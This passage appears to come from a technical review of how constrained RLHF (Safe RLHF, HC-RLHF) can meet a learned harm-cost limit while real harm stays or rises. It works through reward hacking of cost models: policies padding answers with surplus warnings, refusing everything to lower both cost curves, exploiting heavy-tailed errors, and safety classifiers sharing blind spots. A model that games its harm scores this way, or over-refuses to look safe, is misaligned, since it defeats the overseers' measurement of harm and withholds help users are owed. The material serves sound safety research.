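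*Certifiable Safe RLHF* objects to the loss in step 4 on the grounds that rankings can overwhelm the safety labels. Five responses to one prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels, so the most harmful of five safe responses could end up with a score above zero. Whether this happens depends on how often the loss counts each label. In the loss as Dai and colleagues write it, every comparison includes a sign term for each of its two responses. Suppose the highest-scoring safe response has a score above zero. Each comparison with another safe response pushes that score up with a strength of at most 0.5, while the accompanying sign term pushes it down with a strength of more than 0.5. If scores could take any value, those of safe responses would therefore settle at or below zero. A real network can still put a response on the wrong side of zero, but the loss used to train the proxies should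 at least include both sign terms in every comparison.

Step 7 uses several sampled responses per prompt because a single answer can miss occasional harm. Dai and colleagues sampled varied responses during training, at a temperature of 1.2, but in their model-based evaluation they generated one answer per prompt by greedy search, which always picks the most likely next token. If 1% of a policy's responses to a prompt are harmful, 8 samples will include a harmful one about 8% of the time, and 256 samples about 92%. *Constitutional AI* (2022) tracked a learned harm score during training and averaged it over 256 responses to each of 64 held-out prompts. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts, as Lee and colleagues did.

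### The safety line has to stay in place

If researchers recentred harm scores so that the starting policy averages zero, as Gao and colleagues did with reward scores, zero would no longer mark the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Suppose the starting policy has an average proxy cost of 2 and an average gold cost of 3, and training brings them to −4 and 0.5. After recentring, both curves start at zero and end at −6 and −2.5. This makes the final policy look well on the safe side by the gold score, although its average response is still on the harmful side. Recentring also removes the one-point gap from before training, so the final gap shrinks from 4.5 to 3.5.

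Multiplying scores by a positive constant leaves zero alone, and is therefore the safest way to match two scales. A fuller correction turns the proxy cost C into a probability of harm,

P(harmful) = σ( a·C + b ),

with a and b fitted once on labelled responses before training. If b comes out at 1, a response with a proxy cost of zero has a 73% chance of being harmful, and the proxy has put the line in the wrong place. The plot should then show the raw proxy cost as well, because the training limit applies to the raw score. Refitting a and b at each checkpoint would defeat the purpose, since the new fit would absorb the divergence that the experiment is meant to detect.

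A meaningful zero also rules out one measure from the literature on quality rewards. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) expresses overoptimization as the ratio of the average gold score to the average proxy score. With harm costs, the proxy average passes through zero during a normal run. If the gold cost stays at 0.5 while the proxy cost moves from −0.1 to −0.01, the ratio goes from −5 to −50. The difference between the two costs is more stable, moving only from 0.6 to 0.51.

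### An average can hide rare harm

Imagine 100 responses, of which 95 have a cost of −5 and 5 have a cost of +20. Their average is

(95 × (−5) + 5 × 20) / 100 = −3.75.

This policy passes a limit of zero, and also the stricter limit of −3 from the later rounds of Safe RLHF, even though one in twenty of its responses is severely harmful. A policy whose responses all score −2 would pass the limit of zero but fail the limit of −3, even though none of its responses is harmful.

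Safe RLHF limits only the average cost, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) lists several other methods that do the same. In a quality experiment, a few terrible answers among many good ones lower the average a little, and the average may still be a fair summary. It is a worse summary of harm, because the few very harmful answers are the reason for the experiment.

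The experiment should therefore report two other measures alongside the gold curve. The share of responses with a cost above zero gives the frequency of harm, which is 5% in the example. The average of max(0, cost), which is 1.0 in the example, adds some information on severity. It counts safe responses as zero, so very safe answers cannot cancel out harmful ones.

### Refusals can make both curves look good

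A plain refusal is safe by almost any standard, so both the proxy and the gold model should give it a low harm cost on almost every prompt. Quality scores have no equivalent, because no single answer would score high on every prompt. If a policy learns to refuse everything, both cost curves will fall with hardly any gap between them. The policy will also become less helpful, which neither curve measures.

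Harm rates can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a policy answers every request in a test set and 10% of its answers are harmful. After training, it refuses 80% of the requests, and half of the answers it still gives are harmful. The harm rate over all responses is 10% in both cases, but among answered requests it rises from 10% to 50%. A plot should show both rates and the refusal rate.

During training, Lee and colleagues rewarded the policy for not refusing benign and general prompts, and in some runs they added a helpfulness score. After training, they measured refusals on 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and on 1,319 prompts from a similar set. They also compared the trained policy's answers to 805 ordinary instructions with those of the original model.

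In Safe RLHF, the helpfulness reward discourages refusals, but it is also a learned proxy. The harm experiment should therefore include a gold reward for helpfulness. Without one, the plot would not show whether the policy had learned to write refusals that the reward model scores as useful answers.

### The mix of prompts changes the result

The average cost over all prompts depends on the share of prompts that invite harm. Suppose responses to harmful prompts have an average cost of +4 and responses to ordinary prompts an average of −6. The overall average is zero if 60% of the prompts are harmful. If the share is any smaller, the policy meets a limit of zero, even though its responses to harmful prompts still average +4. Adding ordinary prompts can therefore make the same policy meet a limit it had violated.

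In practice, the mix of prompts changes between rounds. In Dai and colleagues' counts, safety-related prompts that the model did not yet handle well made up 66% of the prompts in the first round and 17% in the third, when prompts from red-teaming added another 11%. Prompts unrelated to safety stayed at about 27%. Average costs from the two rounds therefore reflect different prompts as well as different policies, and the change in prompts also affects the multiplier.

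This means fixing the held-out set before training and reporting results for each type of prompt separately. Lee and colleagues' training pool was 40% harmful, 30% borderline and 30% general. Their main measures of missed harm use only responses to harmful prompts, so adding harmless prompts cannot dilute them.

### What to measure, and what each measure misses

In the table, C is proxy cost and G is gold cost, both on a common scale with zero as the safety line.

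| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy–gold gap | average of G − C | whether gold cost is rising or falling; errors in opposite directions cancel |
| False-safe rate | of responses with C ≤ 0, the share with G > 0 | how many responses the proxy passes, and how severe the harm is |
| Gold harm rate | of all responses, the share with G > 0 | severity; harm avoided only by refusing |
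| Rank correlation within a checkpoint | agreement between C and G on the order of responses to the same prompt | a misplaced zero; the size of rare, severe harm |
| Turning point | the amount of optimization at which the gold measure is best | how bad things get afterwards |

Random noise alone can widen the gap. Suppose proxy cost equals gold cost plus independent noise with an average of zero, and both parts follow a normal distribution. A formula that Gao and colleagues use for rewards then gives the expected gold cost of a response with proxy cost C as

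m + (C − m) · V / (V + N),

where m is the average gold cost, V the variance of gold cost and N the variance of the noise. With V = N, choosing responses 8 points below average on the proxy yields responses only 4 points below average on gold. The gap has grown by 4 points, but gold cost is still falling, and under these assumptions it always will. A reversal needs a different explanation, such as a type of response that the proxy systematically underrates.

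The number of responses the proxy passes matters as much as the false-safe rate. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* compared two cost models with human experts on 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF policy. The Safe RLHF cost model passed 94, of which the experts found 8 unsafe. The paper's own cost model passed 786, of which they found 72 unsafe. The false-safe rates are close, at 8.5% and 9.2%, but the paper's model passed nine times as many unsafe responses, mostly because it passed far more responses overall.

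The choice of denominator can reverse the trend. Lee and colleagues measure the harm that Jev confidently passes both as a share of harmful responses and as a share of all responses to harmful prompts. Suppose Jev confidently passes 40 of 400 harmful responses early in training and 20 of 50 later, out of 1,000 responses each time. The first share rises from 10% to 40%, while the second falls from 4% to 2%. The policy has become safer, but Jev catches a smaller share of the harm that remains. This happened in most of the 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. By the main reference judge, the second share fell in all 11, and the fall was statistically significant in 7.

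Proxy and gold cost can also diverge on single prompts in ways that averages across prompts hide. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which does not study harm, counts failures only among outputs that earned a higher training reward than the starting model's outputs. A harm experiment could similarly take the prompts whose average proxy cost has fallen since the start and count those whose average gold cost has risen.

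### Why correlation within a checkpoint can give early warning

The relation between the two costs at a single checkpoint says something about where gold cost will go next. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, study the ideal policy for a fixed λ and prove that raising λ lowers its average proxy cost at a rate of

Var(C) / β,

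where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The same reasoning extends to gold cost. A small increase δ in λ multiplies the probability of each response by about 1 − (δ/β)(C − average C). Responses with above-average proxy cost become rarer and the others more common. Average gold cost therefore falls at a rate of

Cov(G, C) / β,

with the covariance taken over responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. While the two costs rise and fall together, more pressure on the proxy lowers gold cost. When the covariance reaches zero, gold cost flattens, and when it turns negative, gold cost reverses. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, so the formula is better as a warning than as a forecast.

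Pooling all prompts would make the warning unreliable. Harmful prompts tend to produce higher costs on both measures than ordinary ones, so the pooled correlation can stay high even after the correlation within each prompt has disappeared. Refusals are also a problem, because when every response to a prompt is a refusal, the order of their scores is mostly noise.

Rank correlation is less sensitive to outliers than covariance, which makes it steadier but also means it misses some failures. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that two cost distributions can rank everything identically and still have different averages, so that one meets the limit and the other breaks it. Their experiments concern control tasks, but the point is mathematical and also holds for text.

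Where the turning point falls depends on which gold measure is used. Suppose an early checkpoint gives 98 responses at −3 and 2 at +5, for an average of −2.84, and a later one gives the 95 responses at −5 and 5 at +20 from the earlier example, for an average of −3.75. The average gold cost has improved, so it shows no turning point yet, but the harm rate has risen from 2% to 5%, so the turning point has already passed by that measure. The harm rate is the better guide for a safety decision.

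### Choosing a horizontal axis when the multiplier moves

Gao and colleagues could put KL distance on the horizontal axis because each run optimized a single score with fixed settings. Safe RLHF optimizes two scores and keeps changing their weights. The details of its loss show by how much. Dai and colleagues put the KL penalty into both the reward and the cost and then divide the combined loss by 1 + λ. Written as a reward for a whole response, the result is

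( R − λC ) / (1 + λ) − β · log(π/π₀).

The (1 + λ) cancels in the last term, so the KL penalty has the same strength for any value of the multiplier λ. (The preprint by Dai and colleagues has β/2 in place of β, which doesn't affect the cancellation.) The weight on cost is λ/(1 + λ). When λ rises from 1 to 4, that weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the weight on helpfulness drops from 0.5 to 0.2. A hundred steps at λ = 4 therefore optimize the policy harder against the cost model than a hundred steps at λ = 1, and the step count doesn't measure this difference.

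Another flaw of KL distance is that it doesn't measure how much the cost model influenced the policy. Best-of-n shows this most clearly. Chittepu and colleagues chose the best of n responses by r − λc, and for a Llama model they compared λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. The KL distance depends only on n, so with n = 100, for example, all three policies would be 3.6 nats from the starting model, even though the cost model plays no part in the choice at λ = 0. The same holds more loosely for reinforcement learning, where a policy can move many nats while optimizing for helpfulness, with little influence from the cost model.

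KL distance also resets to zero at the start of each round of Safe RLHF, because the model from the previous round becomes the new reference. A third-round policy that has moved 5 nats from its reference may be much further from the original model. Plotting a single curve over all three rounds therefore requires measuring the distance from the original model as well.

Proxy cost measures the pressure on the cost model more directly, but it stops working as a measure once the limit binds. The multiplier then holds average proxy cost near the limit while the policy keeps changing, so many checkpoints share nearly the same horizontal position. The pattern is easiest to see in a plot of gold cost against proxy cost, with a line joining the checkpoints in order. If the line climbs vertically at the limit, harm is rising while proxy cost stays the same.

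The cleanest comparison uses runs with fixed λ, so that the weight on the cost model stays constant within each run. The run at λ = 0 shows how optimizing the helpfulness reward alone changes gold cost. If gold cost at a KL distance of 20 nats is the same with λ = 0 as with λ = 2, then training against the cost model has made the language model no safer at that distance. Subtracting one run's KL distance from the other's would not isolate the cost model's effect, because the two scores favour some of the same responses. Runs with the moving multiplier are still necessary because Safe RLHF uses one in training, but they are hard to interpret without the fixed-λ runs.

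Since no axis is sufficient, each checkpoint should come with a record of several quantities:

- the multiplier and the moving average of cost that drives it;
- proxy cost for each type of prompt, as a full distribution and not only an average;
- KL distance for each type of prompt, from both the current reference and the original model;
- proxy reward, refusal rate and the number of training steps.

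Splitting KL distance by prompt type takes little extra work and can show differences that the average hides. If 40% of the prompts are harmful, a policy that has moved 30 nats on harmful prompts and 2 nats on the rest has an average distance of 13.2 nats, the same as a policy that has moved 13.2 nats on every prompt. The first policy has changed mainly how it responds to harmful requests, where errors in the cost model matter most.

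### What a divergence from each gold standard would show

A plot can include a safety line without having a gold standard. In one figure, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) places responses to the left or right of zero according to its own trained cost model, so the figure shows only proxy cost. The measures that could serve as a gold standard differ in what they share with the proxy.

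| Gold standard | What a divergence would suggest | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Larger cost model | the proxy was too small or had too few labels to copy the gold model | errors in the human labels behind the gold model |
| Cost model trained on held-out data | the policy exploits accidents of the proxy's training sample | errors common to both samples, such as those of the same annotators |
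| Safety classifier or LLM judge | the proxy passes responses that an independent system flags, or the two define harm differently | blind spots that automated judges share |
| Human raters | people see harm that the proxy misses | rare harm, and harm that people fail to notice |

For the synthetic experiment, the best gold standard is a cost model larger than the proxy. According to Coste and colleagues, researchers make the gold model much larger to mimic human preferences, which are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. Because the labels also come from the gold model, any divergence between the two models must come from how the proxy learned those labels. Researchers can use this experiment to learn how cost models fail under optimization, but not whether a particular policy is dangerous to people.

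The "unified" cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation falls between the first two rows. It was trained on data from all three rounds, so its data were broader than those of any one cost model used in training but overlapped with all of them. Like those models, it has 7 billion parameters. It classified 85.83% of held-out responses correctly, almost the same share as the third-round cost model. The test sets differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the two models, but they give little reason to think the evaluator was much stronger than the model it was used to check. It would therefore be informative if the two models' scores diverged, but agreement between them would be weak evidence of safety.

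A separate safety classifier may disagree with the learned harm score in some cases because the two define harm differently. Lee and colleagues' main reference judge has three labels, and they counted "Controversial" as safe to measure only clear harm. Counting it as harmful would have given a different harm rate from the first step. Disagreement at the starting policy is therefore a baseline, and growth beyond it is a better sign that the policy is exploiting an error in the score.

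Classifiers from different developers can also make the same mistakes. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses labeled harmful by humans. Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of those 30, and another classifier, WildGuard, missed 16. Lee and colleagues calculate that Jev and Llama-Guard-3 would have shared about 3 misses if their errors were independent. If a policy shifted toward the kinds of harm that all three miss, all three would rate it safe. Using two different kinds of judge helps somewhat. Lee and colleagues' second reference judge was a general language model, and it detected a significant rise in passed harm in one of the two runs trained against WildGuard.

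General language models have a different weakness as judges, because they may not separate harm from quality. Chittepu and colleagues scored responses to 1,024 prompts with Dai and colleagues' unified models and with GPT-4o-mini, which gave ratings from 1 to 10. Across methods and values of λ, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the unified models' scores. Its ratings of best-of-n responses also barely changed with λ, while the unified cost model's scores changed a lot. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini conflates the two qualities and recommend the unified models for checking the limit. That may be right, but their own cost model learned from BeaverTails, and the unified cost model's data follow the same labelling scheme, so agreement between the two cost models is less reassuring than the recommendation implies.

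Human ratings come closest to measuring the harm that matters, and they can expose errors in the gold judge as well as in the proxy. Lee and colleagues had two annotators label 200 responses from late in training. Of the responses that Jev had passed and the main reference judge had flagged, the annotators called only 13.3% harmful. The reference judge had raised many false alarms, so a false-safe rate based on it alone would have been much too high. The audit also found 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, and none of the language models that Lee and colleagues tried as judges, including frontier models, caught more than one of them.

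Human ratings of harm are also noisy. *Constitutional AI* warns that its 0-to-4 harm scores may be poorly calibrated because crowdworkers differ in how they grade. Rating every checkpoint by hand would also take far too many judgements. A practical design would have two unrelated automated judges score every response and have people rate a sample weighted towards cases where a judge and the proxy disagree. The sample should also include some responses that every automated judge passes, because only those can reveal a blind spot the judges share.

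## Why can proxy cost meet its limit while real harm does not?

A cost limit applies to the cost model's score, which is the real harm plus an error. Training can meet the limit by favoring responses that do less harm or ones whose harm the cost model underestimates, and it usually does some of both. The average response may therefore improve less than the score indicates, stay as harmful as before, or become more harmful. The result depends on which responses the cost model misjudges and on what else training rewards. Most of the theory was developed for rewards that measure general quality, but it also applies to costs with the signs reversed.

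### Selection on noise

The mildest failure is regressional error, named after regression to the mean. It comes from the independent noise described in the previous section, where the expected gold cost at proxy cost C was m + (C − m) · V/(V + N), with m the average gold cost, V its variance and N the variance of the noise. A very low proxy cost is probably due partly to real safety and partly to luck. Gao and colleagues interpret the formula to mean that optimization acts on gold cost and noise in proportion to their variances.

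This alone is enough to make a cost limit fail. If training brings the average proxy cost from m down to 0, the average gold cost only falls to m · N/(V + N). With m = 1, V = 1 and N = 0.5, it ends at 0.33, which still counts as harmful. A stricter limit would solve the problem here, because lowering the average proxy cost to −0.5 brings the average gold cost to 0.

Such noise cannot cause a reversal, because the slope V/(V + N) is always positive, but it can make the gold curve look flat beside the proxy curve. If the noise has nine times the variance of gold cost, the slope is 0.1, so gold cost still falls, but only a tenth as much as proxy cost.

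Gao and colleagues' gold scores for general quality did eventually fall, and they conclude that either the noise broke the formula's assumptions or another kind of error was at work. The formula assumes that gold scores are normally distributed and that the noise is independent of them and either normal or confined to a narrow range, though it is only approximate in the narrow-range case. They also relate the formula to their fitted curves. Proxy scores rise roughly linearly with d, the square root of KL distance, so the amount by which α falls short of the proxy's slope measures the regressional part. They attribute most of β, which bends the gold curve back down, to something else.

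### Leaving the region where the cost model learned

One cause is extremal error. A reward or cost model learns from responses that an earlier policy wrote, and optimization then moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in that data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns that longer is better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps.

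Suppose, for example, that labelled responses contain at most two warnings, and that each warning makes an answer a little safer by telling the reader about a danger. The cost model learns to subtract one point per warning. A policy trained against it could then write six warnings around the same dangerous instructions. The last four would lower the proxy cost by another four points without helping the reader, so the gold cost would stop falling.

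In constrained training, the helpfulness reward can push gold cost up. The surplus warnings bring the average proxy cost below the limit through a scoring error. The Lagrange multiplier then falls, and the policy can add harmful details that it used to leave out.

Gao and colleagues would call the error causal if the warnings had never helped anyone and had merely come from cautious drafts that also left out the dangerous details. They expect causal errors to look much like noise on a plot. They think extremal errors explain most of the decline in their own gold scores, and they interpret the smaller β of larger proxies as a sign that those proxies are more robust to unfamiliar answers. This reading is plausible, but they did not run an experiment to separate the kinds of error.

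### A constrained example with normal distributions

Real harm can rise while proxy cost stays fixed, even if the cost model scores only the kinds of responses found in its training data. The numbers in the example below are invented for illustration.

Let proxy cost be C = H + e, where H is true harm and e is the cost model's error. A negative e means that the model understates the harm. Let R be the helpfulness reward. The trained policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to

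exp( aR − bC ).

This is the ideal solution from the first section, with a = 1/β and b = λ/β, so the multiplier λ equals b/a. Raising a corresponds to a weaker KL penalty or, loosely, to longer training. If H, e and R are jointly normal, the reweighting leaves all variances and covariances alone and shifts each mean by that variable's covariance with aR − bC. When H and e are uncorrelated and e starts with a mean of zero, this gives

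average harm − average proxy cost = b · Var(e) − a · Cov(e, R),

and the KL distance is half the variance of aR − bC.

Now suppose Var(R) = Var(H) = 1, Var(e) = 0.5, Cov(H, R) = 0.3 and Cov(e, R) = −0.2, and that C and H both start with a mean of 1. More helpful responses are then somewhat more harmful, and the cost model tends to underrate the harm of helpful ones. The average proxy cost is 1 + 0.1a − 1.5b, so for each a, exactly one b holds it at a limit of zero.

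| a | b | Average proxy cost | Gap from noise, b · Var(e) | Gap from helpfulness, −a · Cov(e, R) | Average harm | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.32 |

With a = 0, the policy optimizes only the cost, and average harm ends at 0.33, exactly as the regressional formula predicts. As a grows, optimizing for helpfulness selects responses whose harm the proxy understates, so average harm rises while proxy cost stays the same. The cost model scores half of all responses above zero in every row, but the share truly above zero rises from 63% to 71% to 79%. At a of about 2.9, roughly 4.4 nats from where it started, the policy still meets the limit but is as harmful as it was before training.

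A developer watching this run would see little to worry about, because the average cost stays at its limit and λ drops from 0.73 at a = 1 to 0.40 at a = 2, as if the limit had become easier to satisfy. In at least one constrained experiment on general quality, keeping the proxy score steady also failed to keep the gold score steady.

The rise in harm depends on two of the assumed covariances. With H and e uncorrelated, average harm rises with a at a fixed proxy cost whenever

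Cov(H, R) · Var(e) > Cov(e, R) · Var(H).

A perfect cost model has no error, so both sides are zero and harm stays at the limit. If the error is unrelated to helpfulness, harm still rises, but more slowly, from 0.33 to 0.43 to 0.53, because helpful responses are more harmful and only part of the pressure on cost acts on harm. If Cov(e, R) were +0.15, harm would not rise, and above that value it would fall as a grows. A cost model that scores all detailed answers as suspicious might have a positive Cov(e, R). The sign of Cov(e, R) therefore matters a great deal, and the example assumes it.

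Because the example assumes normal distributions, the covariances stay fixed however far the policy moves, so more weight on the cost would always lower harm. A margin would therefore work here. Average harm would be zero if the limit were −0.5 at a = 0, −0.85 at a = 1 and −1.2 at a = 2. But the margin has to grow with optimization, and choosing it requires knowing the error. Extremal errors would change the covariances, and a margin calculated at the start could then be far too small. The example also treats all responses as answers to a single prompt and assumes that training reaches the ideal policy.

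### When large errors are not rare enough

Normal distributions make very large errors almost impossible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what happens without that protection. They studied general rewards, with a proxy reward U equal to true utility V plus an error X. In their definition, a variable is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

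e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

Power laws such as 1/x³ qualify, and the normal distribution does not.

Their central theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy and has a finite mean, then some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL distance from the starting policy. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the combined probability of all responses with proxy rewards above a large threshold t to c/t, while keeping relative probabilities the same within that group and among the remaining responses. This raises the average proxy reward by at least about c, because responses with a total probability of c/t each have a reward above t. The KL distance is roughly the group's new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability grew, and for a heavy tail this goes to zero as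 t increases.

A cost model's dangerous errors are the ones that understate harm. Suppose the chance of an understatement larger than t points is 1/t³, and a policy raises that chance to 4/t. In each row of the table, the policy lowers the average proxy cost by about 6 points.

| Size of understatement | Share of responses before | Share after | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 100 points | 1 in a million | 4% | 0.38 |
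| over 1,000 points | 1 in a billion | 0.4% | 0.06 |
| over 10,000 points | 1 in a trillion | 0.04% | 0.008 |

A policy that began with an average proxy cost of 2 would now be near −4, low enough to meet even the limit of −3 from the later rounds of Safe RLHF. More than 95% of its responses would come from the same distribution as before. A KL penalty would have little effect on such a policy, because the penalty depends on how far probabilities move, and the changes in the table require only tiny movements. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an Alignment Forum post on the same result, adds that someone who only reads the policy's outputs might not be able to tell it from the original.

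A second theorem shows that if true utility, V, is light-tailed, its average can change only a little when the KL distance is small, so these policies are about as good as the starting policy. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster. If V is heavy-tailed, this guarantee does not hold, and according to the post, average utility could even fall without limit. This case matters for safety because rare harms can be extremely severe.

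None of these results requires the error to be independent of utility, but Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring theorem that does. If error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound, then average utility under the ideal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The theorem fits safety poorly because harm has a minimum, and a plain refusal is already about as safe as a response can be. For a cost model, the theorem could suggest at most that harm falls towards that minimum.

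The theorems show that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on training dynamics, and they think it more likely that proxy reward and KL distance both keep growing, which would allow real improvement. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL distance at a fixed target. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits. When KL is fixed and the proxy reward is already large, the policy gains more proxy reward by giving up quality to exploit larger errors than by exploiting errors less often.

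Bounding the reward removes the problem, since a bounded score has no heavy tail. For a cost model, a developer could clip scores at a floor, which would also keep a few extremely low costs from offsetting many high ones. But Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can introduce an error when the true quantity is heavy-tailed. Clipping high costs would introduce such an error, because training would no longer favor a bad answer over a catastrophic one. The forum post also suggests limiting how much more likely the policy can make any single action, instead of limiting the average that KL measures.

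### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, neither of them a cost model. These were a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on the written texts looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but a language model's own texts are a more realistic starting point.

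Sampling provides little information about events rarer than one in several thousand, so the researchers also used a method developed for jailbreaks to search directly for sequences that Starling would overrate. The best sequence scored about 2.2, which is not extreme, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only 0.026 points of average reward. Keeping the best of 1.7 million answers would give a policy about the same distance from Llama, according to the best-of-n formula, and would increase average reward far more.

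This is decent evidence that heavy tails did not drive reward hacking in those two models. It is weaker evidence about stronger searches and about cost models, which nobody tested here. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the reward, not the tails of the error. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error, but the two could in principle differ.

This finding doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw so much overoptimization, since independent, light-tailed errors should not lead to it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are not independent, so features that earn undeserved reward may also make answers worse. They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's private reward models had heavy tails and the public ones do not.

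Even harmless-looking dependence can cause a reversal. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample that translates easily to costs. Let true harm follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The cost model scores clear cases perfectly, and only when harm lies between −1 and 1 does it add a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. This model is unbiased at every level of harm, and its errors are light-tailed. If you keep only responses with a proxy cost below −1, their average harm is −0.74. If you tighten the cut-off to −2, average harm rises to −0.57, and at −4 it is −0.32. Truly very safe responses are scarce, so the lowest scores go to borderline responses with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues give the eventual limit as zero. With these numbers it works out at −1, the edge of the noisy band, but it is still a limit that no amount of further selection can improve on.)

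This case resembles a real cost model more than the independent case does. Annotators agree about flagrant harm and plain refusals but disagree about the responses in between. Optimizing a policy for both helpfulness and low proxy cost would push its answers into that middle range.

### What a high-confidence test guarantees

If a limit on the average is too loose, one response is to require statistical proof that the policy meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* does this for Safe RLHF with HC-RLHF, a Seldonian algorithm. Seldonian algorithms return a solution only if it passes a test, and otherwise report that they found none.

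HC-RLHF sets some prompts aside and trains the policy on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit and K depends on the confidence level and the sample sizes. With 4,000 reserved prompts, 90% confidence and 128 responses per training step, the paper's settings make K about 0.5, so the average has to sit half a standard deviation below the limit. The trained policy then answers the m reserved prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes an upper bound from Student's t-test:

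average cost + t · s / √m,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t is about 1.28 at 90% confidence. If the bound is at or below the limit, HC-RLHF releases the policy. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 5, the allowance for sampling error is only 0.10 points.

Under the theorem, the chance of releasing a policy whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ, which is 10% in the experiments. "True average cost" means the learned cost model's average output over the whole distribution of prompts. The test therefore corrects for using only 4,000 prompts, but not for errors in the cost model, because those errors are part of the quantity it bounds.

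In the constrained Gaussian example, if training holds the average proxy cost at −0.1 instead of 0, the policy at a = 2 passes the test on 4,000 prompts almost every time, even though its average harm is 0.73. Testing on more prompts would only make a pass more certain. The pessimistic limit used in training helps because it acts as a margin. Half a standard deviation of proxy cost is about 0.6 points in this example, and a margin of that size would lower average harm by about 0.4. But K depends on sample sizes and the confidence level, so the margin would match the size of the gap only by chance.

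A guarantee about harm requires an assumption about the gap between harm and proxy cost. Average harm equals average proxy cost plus the average gap, and the test bounds only the proxy cost. If the average gap on the trained policy's own responses is at most Δ, then running the test with a limit of τ − Δ guarantees that average harm is at most τ, with the same confidence. But Δ must bound the gap after training. In the Gaussian example, the average gap rises from zero on the starting policy to 0.80 at a = 2, so a value measured before training would be far too low.

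Theoretical work on constrained alignment makes weaker assumptions about true harm. Du and colleagues assume that there is an unknown true cost within fixed bounds, and that people's harm comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to it. This links the labels to a true cost, but a cost model fitted to those labels can still be wrong about responses unlike the ones people labelled. And if annotators consistently miss some kind of harm, the assumed true cost misses it too.

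HC-RLHF's cost model also learns from rankings alone, without the sign term, so the labels don't determine which score is zero. A policy that passes at τ = 0 has therefore met a threshold that annotators didn't set.

A different gap opens when prompts change after training. The HC-RLHF paper says in its scope statement that the guarantees "assume a stationary prompt distribution between training and deployment". Harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, and users may reword their requests to evade detection. The paper leaves such shifts to future work. Even the guarantee on the learned cost therefore no longer holds when users change their behaviour, and people trying to get harmful answers have every reason to change theirs.

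Two smaller conditions matter in practice. The theorem limits how often HC-RLHF releases an unsafe policy, not the share of released policies that are unsafe. If every candidate is slightly over the limit, up to 10% of them can pass, and every released policy is unsafe. The t-test also assumes that sample averages follow a normal distribution, which is reasonable for 4,000 ordinary scores but less so when the danger comes from rare, very high scores. If one response in 10,000 has an enormous cost, a test on 4,000 prompts will include no such response about two times in three. The paper also gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't require normality but does require bounded costs. If costs can range from −20 to 20, its allowance is about 0.7 points, compared with 0.10 for the t-test above.

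Both experiments used the learned cost model for scoring, so they test the statistical guarantee but provide little evidence about the gap between learned cost and real harm. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never released a policy whose average cost broke the limit on a large held-out set. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, which is the rate the theorem allows. In single runs at each of five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met every limit, while ordinary Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

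The only outside judge was GPT-4o-mini, and no human raters took part. On 100 test prompts, it rated the HC-RLHF version of a Llama model as more harmless than the Safe RLHF version in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, with 25 ties. This lead is of borderline statistical significance. The test also only compares the two policies, so it doesn't show whether either keeps harm below a given limit.

Other refinements replace the average with a stricter requirement. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, identify a weakness of limits on expected cost that they call "safety compensation", and impose a limit on every prompt instead. A 2026 method called RAD, which Chittepu and colleagues list among the successors of Safe RLHF, constrains the whole distribution of costs. Both make it harder for many good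 scores to offset a few terrible ones. Neither helps when a harmful response gets a low cost score, because every version of the limit uses the same cost model.

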